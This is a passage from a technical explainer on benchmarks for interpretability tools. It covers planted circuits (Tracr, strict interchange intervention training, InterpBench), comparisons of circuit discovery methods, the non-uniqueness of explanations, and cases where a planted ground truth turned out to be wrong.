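The `frac_prevs` model worked about as well with six dimensions as with its original 14, but worse with fewer than six. Lindner's group knew what each original dimension meant, so they could see what W had done with it. In a version with eight dimensions, the variables the calculation depends on (the token "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly had their own dimensions. W discarded the dimensions for the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the program never needs to tell apart. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which data vary most, did not separate useful variables from useless ones this way.

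The position variables ended up in superposition. Features can share directions with little interference if they are rarely active together, and a token has only one position. Suppose a network represents three positions as arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Projecting onto the first arrow gives 1 for the first position and −½ for the other two. A unit that outputs zero for negative inputs can therefore detect the first position perfectly, even though the three features share two dimensions. The token "x" and `is_x` also overlapped in the compressed model, probably because they carry nearly the same information.

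Compression was less faithful on the sorting program, where it seemed to change how the target position was encoded. The compressed model's layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues considered giving each layer its own matrix or training other weights too. These changes might have made the models more realistic, but would have made them even less faithful to the original computation.

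Gupta and colleagues object that compression does not change the model's structure, so components that were entirely zero remain zero. For example, the two idle layers of `frac_prevs` are still idle after compression, so a discovery method can reject them as easily as before.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

Another way to preserve a mechanism is to specify what each component must do and let training find the weights. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) developed such a training method in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. They wanted networks that generalise better and are easier to interpret, and were not trying to build a benchmark.

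In one task, a network sees four handwritten digits in a grid and has to name one of them. The top-left digit is a pointer: 0 to 3 means the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom-left and 7 to 9 the bottom-right. To test whether a group of units holds the pointer, a researcher can run the network on a grid whose pointer is 2, but replace those units' activations with the ones from a grid whose pointer is 8. If the units hold the pointer and nothing else that affects the answer, the network should name the bottom-right digit of the first grid.

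This is an interchange intervention. The input that the model processes is the base, and the input that supplies the replacement activations is the source:

IntInv(M, base, source, V) = the output of model M on the base input, with V set to the value it has on the source input

Resample ablation is the same operation. The difference lies in how researchers use it. In circuit discovery, they look for any change in the output, whereas here they know in advance what the new output should be, because they can perform the same swap on a simple high-level model such as a program. An alignment, Π, records which network components correspond to each high-level variable V. The high-level model H is a causal abstraction of the network N if, for every base and source:

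IntInv(H, base, source, V) = κ(IntInv(N, base, source, Π(V)))

Here κ converts the network's output into an answer, usually the one with the highest score. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base-source pairs for which the two sides agree.

A network can get every ordinary input right and still fail this test. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" from inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden units are supposed to hold x₁ and x₂ separately, but each also picks up a little of the other input:

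- h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
- h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.55 otherwise, so all four answers are correct. If we copy h₁ from a source in which only x₁ is 1 into a base in which only x₂ is 1, both high-level variables are true, so the answer should be "true". But h₁ is 0.45 and h₂ is 0.5, so the sum is only 0.95. On ordinary inputs, the small contributions of 0.05 had brought the sum above 1.

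There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each hidden unit, or 32 interventions in all. The network gets 26 right, an accuracy of 81.25 per cent.

### Training a network to pass

Interchange intervention training turns the test into a loss:

L_IIT = Σ Loss(IntInv(H, base, source, V), IntInv(N, base, source, Π(V)))

The loss is a sum over pairs of inputs. Each training step swaps the same variable in both models, treats the high-level model's output as the correct answer, and adjusts the network's weights to bring its output closer to that answer. Backpropagation goes through both runs of the network because the swapped-in activations came from the source run. If the loss is zero for all pairs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network.

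In the example, a single update raised the accuracy to 100 per cent. It increased the main weights slightly and lowered the threshold, but left the stray weights of 0.05 in place. The hidden units still mix the two inputs a little, though no longer enough to change any answer, and the loss is not zero.

Interchange training allows more encodings than Lindner and colleagues' compression loss, which compares layer outputs directly and so penalizes any new encoding. A sorting network trained with interchange may store the target position as one number or many, as long as swapping the stored position between inputs has the right effect.

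### Components with no assigned role

Interchange training never intervenes on a component that has no counterpart in the high-level model, so it doesn't directly constrain what that component does. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a high-level model that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three nodes, only one of which is meant to be in the circuit. Training could go wrong by making that node compute 3x + 2 while the other two add x and −x. The extra terms cancel, so every output is correct, and replacing the first node's value with its value on another input also gives the expected result. But each of the other two nodes still affects the output. With x = 1 as the base, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Replacing the second node's value with the one it has when x = 4 gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8.

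A discovery method that included all three nodes would be describing the network correctly, but the answer key would mark two of them as false positives. To prevent this, Gupta's group add a strictness loss:

L_strict = Σ Loss(y_base, IntInv(N, base, source, U))

U is a component outside the planted circuit, and y_base is the correct answer for the base input. Replacing U's activation with its activation from any source input should leave the answer unchanged. In the example, the squared error would be (8 − 5)² = 9, and training would push the second node towards writing the same value for every x. A third term, the behaviour loss, measures the error in the network's answers when there is no intervention. The combined method is called strict interchange intervention training.

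Gupta's group tested whether the strictness loss was necessary by training models with and without it, then swapping each component's activations and counting how often the output changed. Many components outside the circuit had large effects when the models were trained without the loss, but the effects were nearly always zero when it was used. In the main models, the largest average effect of a component outside the circuit was 9 per cent, in the model for `frac_prevs`.

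### The InterpBench models

InterpBench contains 86 transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained in this way. Of these, 85 started as RASP programs, 59 from TracrBench and 26 written by GPT-4. Tracr compiled each program, and the compiled model served as the high-level model for training a new transformer. The paper's main evaluation covers 16 of these models. Their tasks include detecting spam from keywords, removing repeated tokens, and classifying tokens as rare, common or frequent.

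The new transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, while Tracr's usually have one or two, so a discovery method has spare heads to reject. Each head in the compiled model corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new model, and each MLP layer corresponds to the MLP layer at the same depth. Training used between 20,000 and 120,000 random inputs per task and usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

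The 16 main models were trained until they scored 100 per cent on two measures, using a separate set of inputs. A score of 100 per cent on interchange intervention accuracy means that the circuit's components always responded to swaps as the compiled model did. The same score on strict accuracy means that swaps elsewhere never changed the output. Some of the models added later finished slightly below 100 per cent on one or both.

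The remaining model performs the indirect-object task with a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2. One step finds a name that occurs twice, another passes it on as a name to avoid, and the last raises the scores of all the other names. Gupta's group assigned each step to a whole layer of this six-layer model, so the planted circuit specifies which layer performs each step but not which of the layer's heads perform it.

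The planted circuit is much easier to distinguish from the rest of its network than the one in GPT-2. Swapping the activations of a component in the planted circuit changed the answer in at least 48 per cent of cases, and swaps outside it almost never did. Gupta's group ran the same test on GPT-2, guided by the circuit that Wang and colleagues had identified manually. Swaps inside that circuit changed the answer in 2.8 per cent of cases on average and swaps outside it in 0.9 per cent, but some components outside had larger effects than some inside. Gupta's group left GPT-2's first MLP layer out of these averages because Wang and colleagues had not studied it, although swapping its activations changed the answer in 99.9 per cent of cases.

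### How trained do the weights look?

Gupta and colleagues compared several transformers that compute `frac_prevs` by measuring how far the distribution of weights in each model's first MLP output matrix was from that of an ordinarily trained transformer. The KL divergence was 6.87 for the Tracr model, 0.16 for a model trained with the strictness loss and 0.12 for one trained without it. By this measure, preventing unassigned components from affecting the output makes the weights only slightly less realistic.

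A histogram records how common each size of weight is, but not how the weights are arranged, so two matrices with the same histogram can compute very different things. Superposition is also still missing, according to Gupta's group, because each InterpBench model performs one small task with too few features for it to appear. They left out sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to separate features that share directions, for the same reason. Lindner's compressed models do contain superposition, but they still have idle layers.

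Still, circuits were harder to find in the new weights. On all but five tasks, ACDC's edge AUROC was at least as high on the Tracr model as on the strictly trained one. Gupta's group also found signs that ACDC behaves similarly on strictly trained and ordinarily trained models.

### What the strictness loss still permits

A component outside the circuit can contribute to the output, as long as its contribution is constant. If one head always adds 7 and a later layer always subtracts 7, swapping the head's activations between inputs doesn't change the output, but setting them to zero shifts it by 7.

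Zero ablation did reveal effects of this kind in the InterpBench models. In one model, which computes the share of opening tokens so far minus the share of closing tokens, at least half of the components outside the circuit changed the output in at least 75 per cent of cases when Gupta and colleagues set them to zero. None of them had a measurable effect under resample ablation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

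Conversely, a component inside the circuit can appear to have no effect, depending on how it is ablated. In the model for a program that returns its input unchanged, replacing one labelled component's activations with those from another input (resample ablation) never affected the output, but setting them to zero changed it about 35 per cent of the time. A method that relies on resample ablation would leave this component out of the circuit and score lower as a result.

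Ablating everything outside the circuit at once is a harder test. When Gupta's group replaced all those components with their average activations, the 14 models that classify tokens still had accuracies between 63 and 100 per cent. The model for `frac_prevs` gave no answers within 0.05 of the right fraction, the tolerance for counting an answer as correct. With a tolerance of 0.25, which is generous for a number between 0 and 1, it got only 84 per cent right.

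Gupta's group explain that ablating many components together can push a network into states it never normally reaches. But replacing the components outside the circuit with their averages would have made no difference if each one's output had been the same on every input and at every position, so some of them must still have been varying. The original strictness loss swaps only one of these components at a time, so it can miss small effects that add up, as well as backup behaviour, in which one component takes over when another is disturbed. For the models added later, Gupta's group instead included each outside component in a swap with 50 per cent probability, so that training disturbs many of them together.

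The training also covers only inputs from the task. On an unfamiliar input, a component that had been constant may start to vary and affect the output. A tool that probes the network with such inputs could then report a connection that exists but is missing from the answer key.

Finally, the training does not constrain the parts inside an attention head. A head might perform its function by changing where it attends, what it moves, or both. Gupta's group therefore scores discovery methods on whole heads, counting a head as selected if the method selects its query, key or value.

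### Ranking five discovery methods

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main models: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, subnetwork probing with node masks, and subnetwork probing with edge masks. They compared the methods' edge AUROCs using a significance test and an effect size, defined as the chance that, with one score drawn at random from each of two methods, the first method's score is higher, counting ties as half.

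| ACDC compared with | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beat EAP and node-based probing, and was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG. Earlier comparisons on a few compiled programs and manually identified circuits had left it unclear whether ACDC was better than node-based probing. The larger set of known circuits settled that question, at least for small models that run simple algorithms.

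The result for edge-based probing is less convincing. The paper describes its test as unpaired, but several of the p-values are exactly what a paired test on 16 models would produce. A paired test compares two methods model by model, so it can detect a consistent but tiny advantage, which would explain why an effect of 0.541 was significant. Five methods also allow ten pairwise comparisons, and after a standard correction for that many, a p-value of 0.0004 would remain significant but one of 0.028 would not.

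Part of the ranking may be a side effect of how the models were made. Gupta's group found that the gradients in these models were very small, possibly because the models were trained until they were perfect. Small gradients could put EAP and subnetwork probing, which depend on gradients, at a disadvantage to ACDC, which does not. Gradient methods might do relatively better on ordinary language models, which are never trained to perfection on a single task. EAP-IG also uses gradients, but it averages them over several points and did not seem to be affected.

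### Can more models be made?

Tan and colleagues wanted enough known circuits to train a discovery method on some and test it on others. They tried strict training on 30 more programs from TracrBench, reloaded each finished model and checked whether it still matched its program on new inputs. They kept eight models; 21 failed, and one program did not compile within the time limit.

Gupta's group found that too little weight on the strictness loss let components outside the circuit affect the output, while too much weakened the circuit itself. On some tasks, the results also varied considerably with the random starting weights. If most attempts fail, the models that train successfully may overrepresent programs that are easy to train, and those circuits may also be easier for discovery methods to find.

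InterpBench is also less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 of its models because each had the same circuit as one of eight others they kept. Many InterpBench programs apply one function to every number in a list, such as squaring it or taking its sine, and a single MLP layer can do any of these. Averaging a method's score over the whole collection would count such circuits many times. Tan and colleagues also found that one released model was defective.

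After these exclusions, they had 25 models for training and 16 for the final test. They kept models with similar programs or matching circuits on the same side of the split, so their method could not score well by memorizing near copies of the test models.

### Learning to recognise circuits

Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which processes items joined by connections. Here the items are the candidate edges of a transformer. For each edge, the network receives the activations at the edge's source on an original and a corrupted input, the signal the edge carries on each, and gradients that indicate how much that signal matters. Connected edges exchange information, a process called message passing, before the network scores them. An edge's importance can depend on its neighbours, because two signals entering the same component may have a joint effect that differs from the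 sum of their separate effects.

They chose among 46 configurations by cross-validation on the 25 training models. The selected network had a median edge AUROC of 0.946 on the 16 test models, compared with 0.926 for a version without message passing. Their adaptation of PGExplainer, a tool for explaining graph neural networks, had a median of 0.950. It trains a separate small network for each transformer to produce masks that preserve the transformer's output, so training requires no known circuits. EAP-IG, which needs no training, had a higher median than all three.

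These figures come from circuits of ten fixed sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them. When Tan's group drew the curves using every available threshold, the ranking changed. They also measured how many true edges each method found when it could return no more edges than the planted circuit contains:

| Method | Median AUROC, all thresholds | Share of returned edges that are true | Share of true edges found |
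|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 71% | 56% |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 58% | 58% |
| EAP | 0.960 | 60% | 59% |
| Graph neural network | 0.945 | 53% | 46% |
| Adapted PGExplainer | 0.887 | 50% | 49% |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 50% | 47% |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.848 | 50% | 36% |

The graph network's AUROC in this table comes from a different configuration than its other two values, because cross-validation selected a different configuration for each way of drawing the curves.

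AUROC can be misleading here because the median planted circuit contains only 5.7 per cent of the possible edges. A method that scores about 0.95 can still miss half the circuit. The last two columns also show a larger benefit from message passing than the median AUROCs do (0.946 with it, 0.926 without). Without it, the share of returned edges that were true fell from 53 to 38 per cent, and the share of true edges found fell from 46 to 30 per cent.

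EAP's result is hard to reconcile with its last place in the earlier ranking. Tan and colleagues used a different selection of models and a different procedure for turning scores into circuits, and either could explain the difference. ACDC and EAP-IG did well in both papers, so their lead on these models is better supported than the order of the methods below them.

### Three ways to hold a mechanism in place

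KBANN's optional penalty acted on individual weights. Strict training lets every weight change and holds the components to their causal roles instead.

| | KBANN | Raw Tracr | Strict interchange training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is inserted | If-then rules, as weights and biases | A RASP program, as calculated weights | A circuit, from a compiled program or drawn up by hand |
| Does training follow? | Yes, to correct the rules | No | Yes; training is what inserts the circuit |
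| What holds the structure in place | The starting weights, with an optional penalty for moving them | The fixed weights | Losses that reward the right response to swaps inside the circuit and no response to swaps outside it |
| What the tool's output is compared with | The correct rules where known; otherwise the right answers and the network's own outputs | The program, its variables and the edges derived from them | The planted edges between whole heads and MLP layers |

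## Is the planted circuit the only correct answer?

Scoring a tool against planted edges is fair only if the answer key is correct, complete and unique. The key is correct if the network computes the behaviour in the way the key describes, complete if nothing outside the planted circuit contributes, and unique if no other account fits the evidence equally well.

Construction mainly helps ensure that a circuit's labels are correct. Tracr calculates its weights from a program, so the labelled components perform the labelled steps. Further training can change what the components do, so KBANN's extraction methods had to assume that units kept their meanings. It is harder to ensure that the circuit is complete, because a trained network can use any of its components, including those outside the planted circuit. Gupta and colleagues added the strictness loss to address this, but it covers only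 the kinds of swap used in training.

A second description can also fit a network that was built from the first. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can single out one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria researchers use to judge it.

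### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. At least two sets of rules compute it, and each gives a small network with two hidden units:

- In the one-sided network, the hidden units detect "A and not B" and "B and not A". The output is true if either unit is active.
- In the overlap network, the hidden units detect "A or B" and "A and B". The output is true if "A or B" is active and "A and B" is not.

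Suppose every unit's activation is exactly 1 or 0:

| True inputs | "A and not B" | "B and not A" | "A or B" | "A and B" | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | True |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | True |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | False |

The networks give the same output on every possible input, so they can only be distinguished by looking inside them, for example by swapping one hidden activation. In this test, each network runs with only A true, but its first hidden unit takes the activation it had in a run with only B true. In the one-sided network, that unit computes "A and not B", so its activation drops from 1 to 0 and the output becomes false. In the overlap network, it computes "A or B", which is 1 in both runs, so the output stays true.

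Some interventions don't distinguish the two networks. For example, when only A is true, setting the first hidden unit to zero makes the output false in both. Zero ablation does distinguish them when both inputs are true. Removing "A and B" then changes the overlap network's output from false to true, while removing either hidden unit of the one-sided network leaves its output false.

### A path with a copy

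Now add a third hidden unit to the overlap network, an exact copy of "A or B". The output is true when:

("A or B") + (copy of "A or B") − 2 × ("A and B") > ½

Removing either copy alone doesn't change the output on any of the four inputs, but removing both makes it false on all four. This is more extreme than the committee network, where removing one hidden unit lowered the output.

Three circuits now compute exclusive-or perfectly: one with the original unit, one with the copy and one with both. If an experimenter planted the original and the copy appeared during training, the answer key would be correct but incomplete. It would list six edges, three for each of the planted circuit's two hidden units. ACDC would discard either the original or the copy, whichever it tested first. If it kept the copy, it would return six edges, only three of them in the key, and would be scored as finding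 half the circuit even though its circuit gets every answer right.

The number of possible circuits grows quickly with the number of copies. Any selection that includes at least one copy works, provided the weight on "A and B" is large enough to outweigh all the copies combined, so ten copies of the unit allow 1,023 different circuits. To find such backups, a researcher has to ablate components in groups. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and larger groups add many more combinations.

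### The ablation helps to define the circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders argue that a set of inputs does not determine a single best circuit. Researchers judge a circuit by how much of the model's behavior remains when they ablate the rest of the model, and different ablations remove different information.

The correct circuit can depend on the ablation method, as Miller and colleagues showed with the two Tracr programs that Conmy and colleagues had used. For example, the edge in `frac_prevs` that carries only token positions belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Conmy and colleagues had run methods with resample ablation but scored them against the zero-ablation circuit. Miller's group adapted two of the methods, subnetwork probing and head importance scores, to work on edges instead of nodes. When they scored these two and ACDC against the resample-ablation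 circuit, all three methods recovered both programs' circuits perfectly.

The program establishes that the attention head reads the positions, but an experiment in which the positions never change cannot detect this. A method that relies on such an experiment is therefore not mistaken when it leaves the edge out. Miller's group treat the choice of ablation as part of the question. With zero ablation, the question is how the network computes the fraction from scratch, and with resample ablation, it is how the network does so given that the positions are fixed.

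Ordinary models leave more room for such choices. Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect-object circuit recovered 87 per cent of the gap between the two names' logits. Miller's group ablated edges instead of nodes, which matches how the circuit was specified, and the median score was well above 100 per cent. The order of averaging also affects the score. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's gap is 3 and 2. Averaging the gaps first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100 per cent, but averaging the two percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 per cent.

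### Counting the explanations of one small network

Méloux's group trained a network to compute exclusive-or and then tried to list every explanation of the network. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, it was small enough to search exhaustively, which they did in two directions.

They first ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with everything else deleted, and found 85 that classified all the test inputs correctly. For each of these, they looked for ways to treat each neuron as a logic gate whose values were consistent with the neuron's activations. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 altogether.

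They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Within their complexity limit, 56 formulas compute exclusive-or. They tested two, searching for groups of neurons that represented each formula's intermediate steps and behaved exactly as the formula predicts under interchange interventions. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each formula. A swap could distinguish the one-sided network from the overlap network because it was clear which unit to swap, whereas this search could vary both the neurons and the ranges of activation that counted as true.

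When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates.

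These counts assume that researchers really use these criteria, and that two accounts conflict if they name different algorithms or different locations. Both assumptions can be challenged. An exhaustive search counts a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra edge as two, although they give nearly the same explanation of how the network works. Running a circuit by itself also shows what that part of the network could do alone, which may not be what it does when the other neurons are active. Méloux's group themselves suggest a stricter criterion that would require researchers to explain why the excluded parts don't matter. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough, because a rival explanation may have only one more node.

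They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. One that lets people predict and control a network's behaviour may be useful even if another does so equally well. This standard is reasonable for many practical purposes, but not for a benchmark that marks one of the two explanations wrong.

It is less clear whether large models have the same problem. Méloux's group trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, but the earlier layers were too large to search.

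*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) provides some evidence in the other direction. It compares the smallest version of GPT-2 with five models of the same design, trained from different random starting points, on the indirect-object task. All six are at least 98.9 per cent accurate. In each of the five, exactly one pair of attention heads is sufficient by the paper's measure, whereas GPT-2 needs three heads. The same behaviour had different circuits in different networks, but the smallest circuit in each of the five models was unique. This uniqueness may be partly because whole heads are much coarser units than the neurons in Méloux's networks.

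### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Geiger and colleagues' original method matched each variable of an algorithm to particular neurons. A later method, distributed alignment search, learns a map from the network's activations to the variables. It transforms a layer's activations with a reversible function, swaps some of the resulting coordinates between two inputs, and reverses the transformation. Gradient descent adjusts the function until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

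Researchers usually allow only linear functions, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that performs it. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
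- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The overlap network shows why the second assumption matters. Its hidden units have the values 1 and 0 whether only A is true or only B is, so no function of them can recover "A and not B". But if the "A or B" unit had an activation of 0.98 for A alone and 0.97 for B alone, a sufficiently flexible function could use the difference to create a coordinate for "A and not B". After a swap, the function could turn any new combination of coordinates into activations that produce the required output. Such activations must exist under the third assumption. The network would then pass as an implementation of the one-sided rules, even though nothing in its own computation depended on the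 difference between 0.98 and 0.97.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task, using an algorithm with one intermediate variable that recorded the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy was perfect for randomly initialized models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, even with training. In these cases the algorithm must have come from the map, since the network could not have supplied it. With linear maps, accuracy on the 410-million-parameter model was close to perfect only after full training.

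In a smaller experiment, the task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors were of the same kind, both matched or both unmatched. One candidate algorithm copied the first vector and then worked out the answer. Accuracy for this algorithm stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter's group attribute this to a map with too little capacity, since the theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists but not that training will find it.

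Allowing only linear maps avoids this problem, as Sutter's group agree, but the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, whose representations are clearly nonlinear. It also reports that nobody had yet found a nonlinear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained language model. The restriction therefore looks safer for language models than for the small networks in which researchers usually plant mechanisms.

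Another precaution is to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If the map does as well there, its success on the trained network is not evidence about what the network learned. Researchers faced a similar problem with probes, small models trained to read information from a network's activations, and tried to control for how much a probe could memorise. They never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter's group see no principled way to weigh the two for maps either.

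This problem affects tools that search for a map and then judge it by interchange intervention accuracy. On a planted model, an experimenter can at least check whether the map points to the right components. InterpBench's labels are not affected in the same way, because Gupta and colleagues assigned variables to whole heads and layers before training.

### Patterns in the data that the network ignores

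Sometimes the planted answer is wrong. Researchers testing explanation tools for graph neural networks often plant the known pattern in the data rather than in the network. They might attach a "house", a square with a triangle on top, to some of the graphs, train a network to recognise those graphs, and score a tool by whether it highlights the house. But the network may have found another way to solve the task.

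Faber and colleagues (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, identified several ways in which this goes wrong. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises four of them:

- The network may give one class as its default answer and look for evidence only of the other, so the default class's pattern plays no part.
- Part of a pattern may be enough to identify it, in which case the tool has no reason to highlight the rest.
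- A trivial method, such as highlighting the nearest neighbours, may match the pattern without any reference to the network.
- The network's design may force it to process parts of the graph outside the pattern, so a tool cannot isolate the pattern.

Faber's group did not give up on known answers. They built three new benchmarks that were meant to avoid these problems.

*DT+GNN* (2022) shows the default-answer problem in a graph network that makes its decisions with decision trees, which people can read directly. On a data set with houses in one class and cycles in the other, the network learned to recognise houses and treated everything else as a cycle. A tool that correctly reported this would have been marked wrong for failing to highlight the cycles. The paper also criticises a common answer key for MUTAG, a data set of molecules. Earlier studies had counted a group of one nitrogen and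 two oxygen atoms as the correct explanation, but every molecule in the data contains that group, so its presence cannot distinguish the classes.

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that, for several types of node, the square or the triangle alone predicted the network's answer about as well as the whole house. The paper recommends testing candidate patterns against each trained network and using the best one as the ground truth. This would remove labels that the network's behaviour contradicts. But the test compares patterns with the network's outputs, and two different mechanisms can have identical outputs, as the exclusive-or example shows.

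### A toy model that learned something else

A second mistaken ground truth concerned the network's own computation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that splits a network's weights into components, ideally one for each input feature. One test network had 100 inputs but only 50 neurons. For each input x, it had to compute ReLU(x), which is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Usually only a few inputs were nonzero at a time.

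With 50 neurons, the simplest solution is to compute 50 of the 100 functions perfectly and ignore the rest. Active inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, so the average squared error is 1/6 for each ignored function and 1/12, or 0.083, over all 100. The trained network had a lower error, so it seemed to perform computation in superposition, where functions share neurons so that a network can compute more functions than it has neurons. Braun's group called what the network did "compressed computation" and suspected that it might differ subtly from computation in superposition, because the solution seemed to depend less than expected on how many inputs were active.

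Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident of the design. The network stored its 100 inputs as random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Random directions in such a space are nearly at right angles, but not exactly, so reading one input back also picks up a little of the others. Bhagat's group showed that this is equivalent to training the 50 neurons on a different target:

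y = ReLU(x) + Mx

The matrix M mixes the inputs. Without M, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. When a network trained with M continued training without it, the error immediately returned to the level of the simple solution. The network's advantage also grew with the size of M, up to a point. Most of each neuron's weights lay in the 50 directions that matter most in M, which suggests that the neurons were largely correcting for the mixing.

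The "probably" in the title is justified because Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out what the trained network was doing. They built weights from M alone that also beat the simple solution, but those weights did not match the trained network's performance. Still, anyone who had used the network as a known example of computation in superposition could have blamed a tool for failing to find something that was not there.

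Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repaired the test in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Heimersheim had worked on both earlier papers. The pair removed the source of the mixing and trained the network on the fourth power of each error instead of the square, which penalises large errors more heavily. Suppose a network can either get one function right and miss the other by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, which favours ignoring one function, whereas the fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, which favours sharing the network between both.

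The new network computed all 100 functions about equally well. Each input had its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 sets. To check that these sets identified the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one input onto another input's neurons, for every pair of inputs with sets of equal size. The network's strongest output was always the one for the second input.

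The researchers plan to use the trained network as a ground truth for testing interpretability tools. Strong evidence supports their description of how it works, but the description is incomplete. A simplified network with the same sets of neurons and only three adjustable numbers had a loss 1.13 times the trained network's, and they could not fully explain the difference. The task also doesn't require those particular sets, because a network with hand-designed sets did slightly better than the simplified one, with a loss 1.12 times the trained network's. A tool tested on the trained network should find the sets that this network uses, but training another network could produce different ones.

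### How to read a mismatch

When a tool's answer differs from the key, the experimenter can intervene on the components they disagree about before deciding which is at fault:

| Result of the intervention | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Swapping a labelled component's activations does not have the effect the label predicts | The label is incorrect |
| An unlabelled component affects the output, either alone or when others are also ablated | The label is incomplete |
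| The tool's account and the key both predict the results of every intervention tried | Both descriptions are valid for those interventions |
| The key predicts the results and the tool's account does not | The tool is wrong |

The experimenter should use the same ablation for the key and the tool, or state that the ablations differ. Otherwise, a mismatch between the key and the tool's output may come only from the difference in ablation, as it did for the position edge in `frac_prevs`.

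The duplicated path shows that whether a result is correct depends on what it is presented as. Suppose a tool returns the unplanted copy of "A or B". This is correct if the result is presented only as a circuit that computes exclusive-or, and the benchmark should accept either copy. But as a list of everything in the network that contributes, both the tool's result and the answer key are wrong, because each omits the other copy. Ablating both copies together would reveal these omissions, but ablating them one at a time would not.

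## What have planted truths of other kinds shown about interpretability tools?

The tests so far have mostly compared a tool's answer with a planted mechanism, such as a set of rules, a program or a circuit. Experimenters can also learn something when they know less than that. They might know only the features that make up a set of activations, the input that triggers a wrong answer, or the behaviour that a model hides. What they know limits what they can check:

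| What the tool examines | What the experimenters know | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated microprocessor | Its complete design | Any claim about how it works |
| Synthetic activations | The features, and when each is active | Whether the tool finds those features |
| An image classifier with hidden triggers | Each trigger and the answer it produces | Whether the tool reveals the trigger |
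| A language model with a hidden behaviour | The behaviour | Whether the tool helps someone discover it |

Only the microprocessor comes with an account of how its parts produce its behaviour.

### A microprocessor with a known design

Neuroscientists also lack ground truth for the system they study, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on the processor of an early Atari games console. Engineers had already photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out its wiring and written a simulator that tracks all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip starting up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour.

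They knew that a good explanation would describe how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and uses its arithmetic unit to change the numbers held in its registers. It would also describe how the arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

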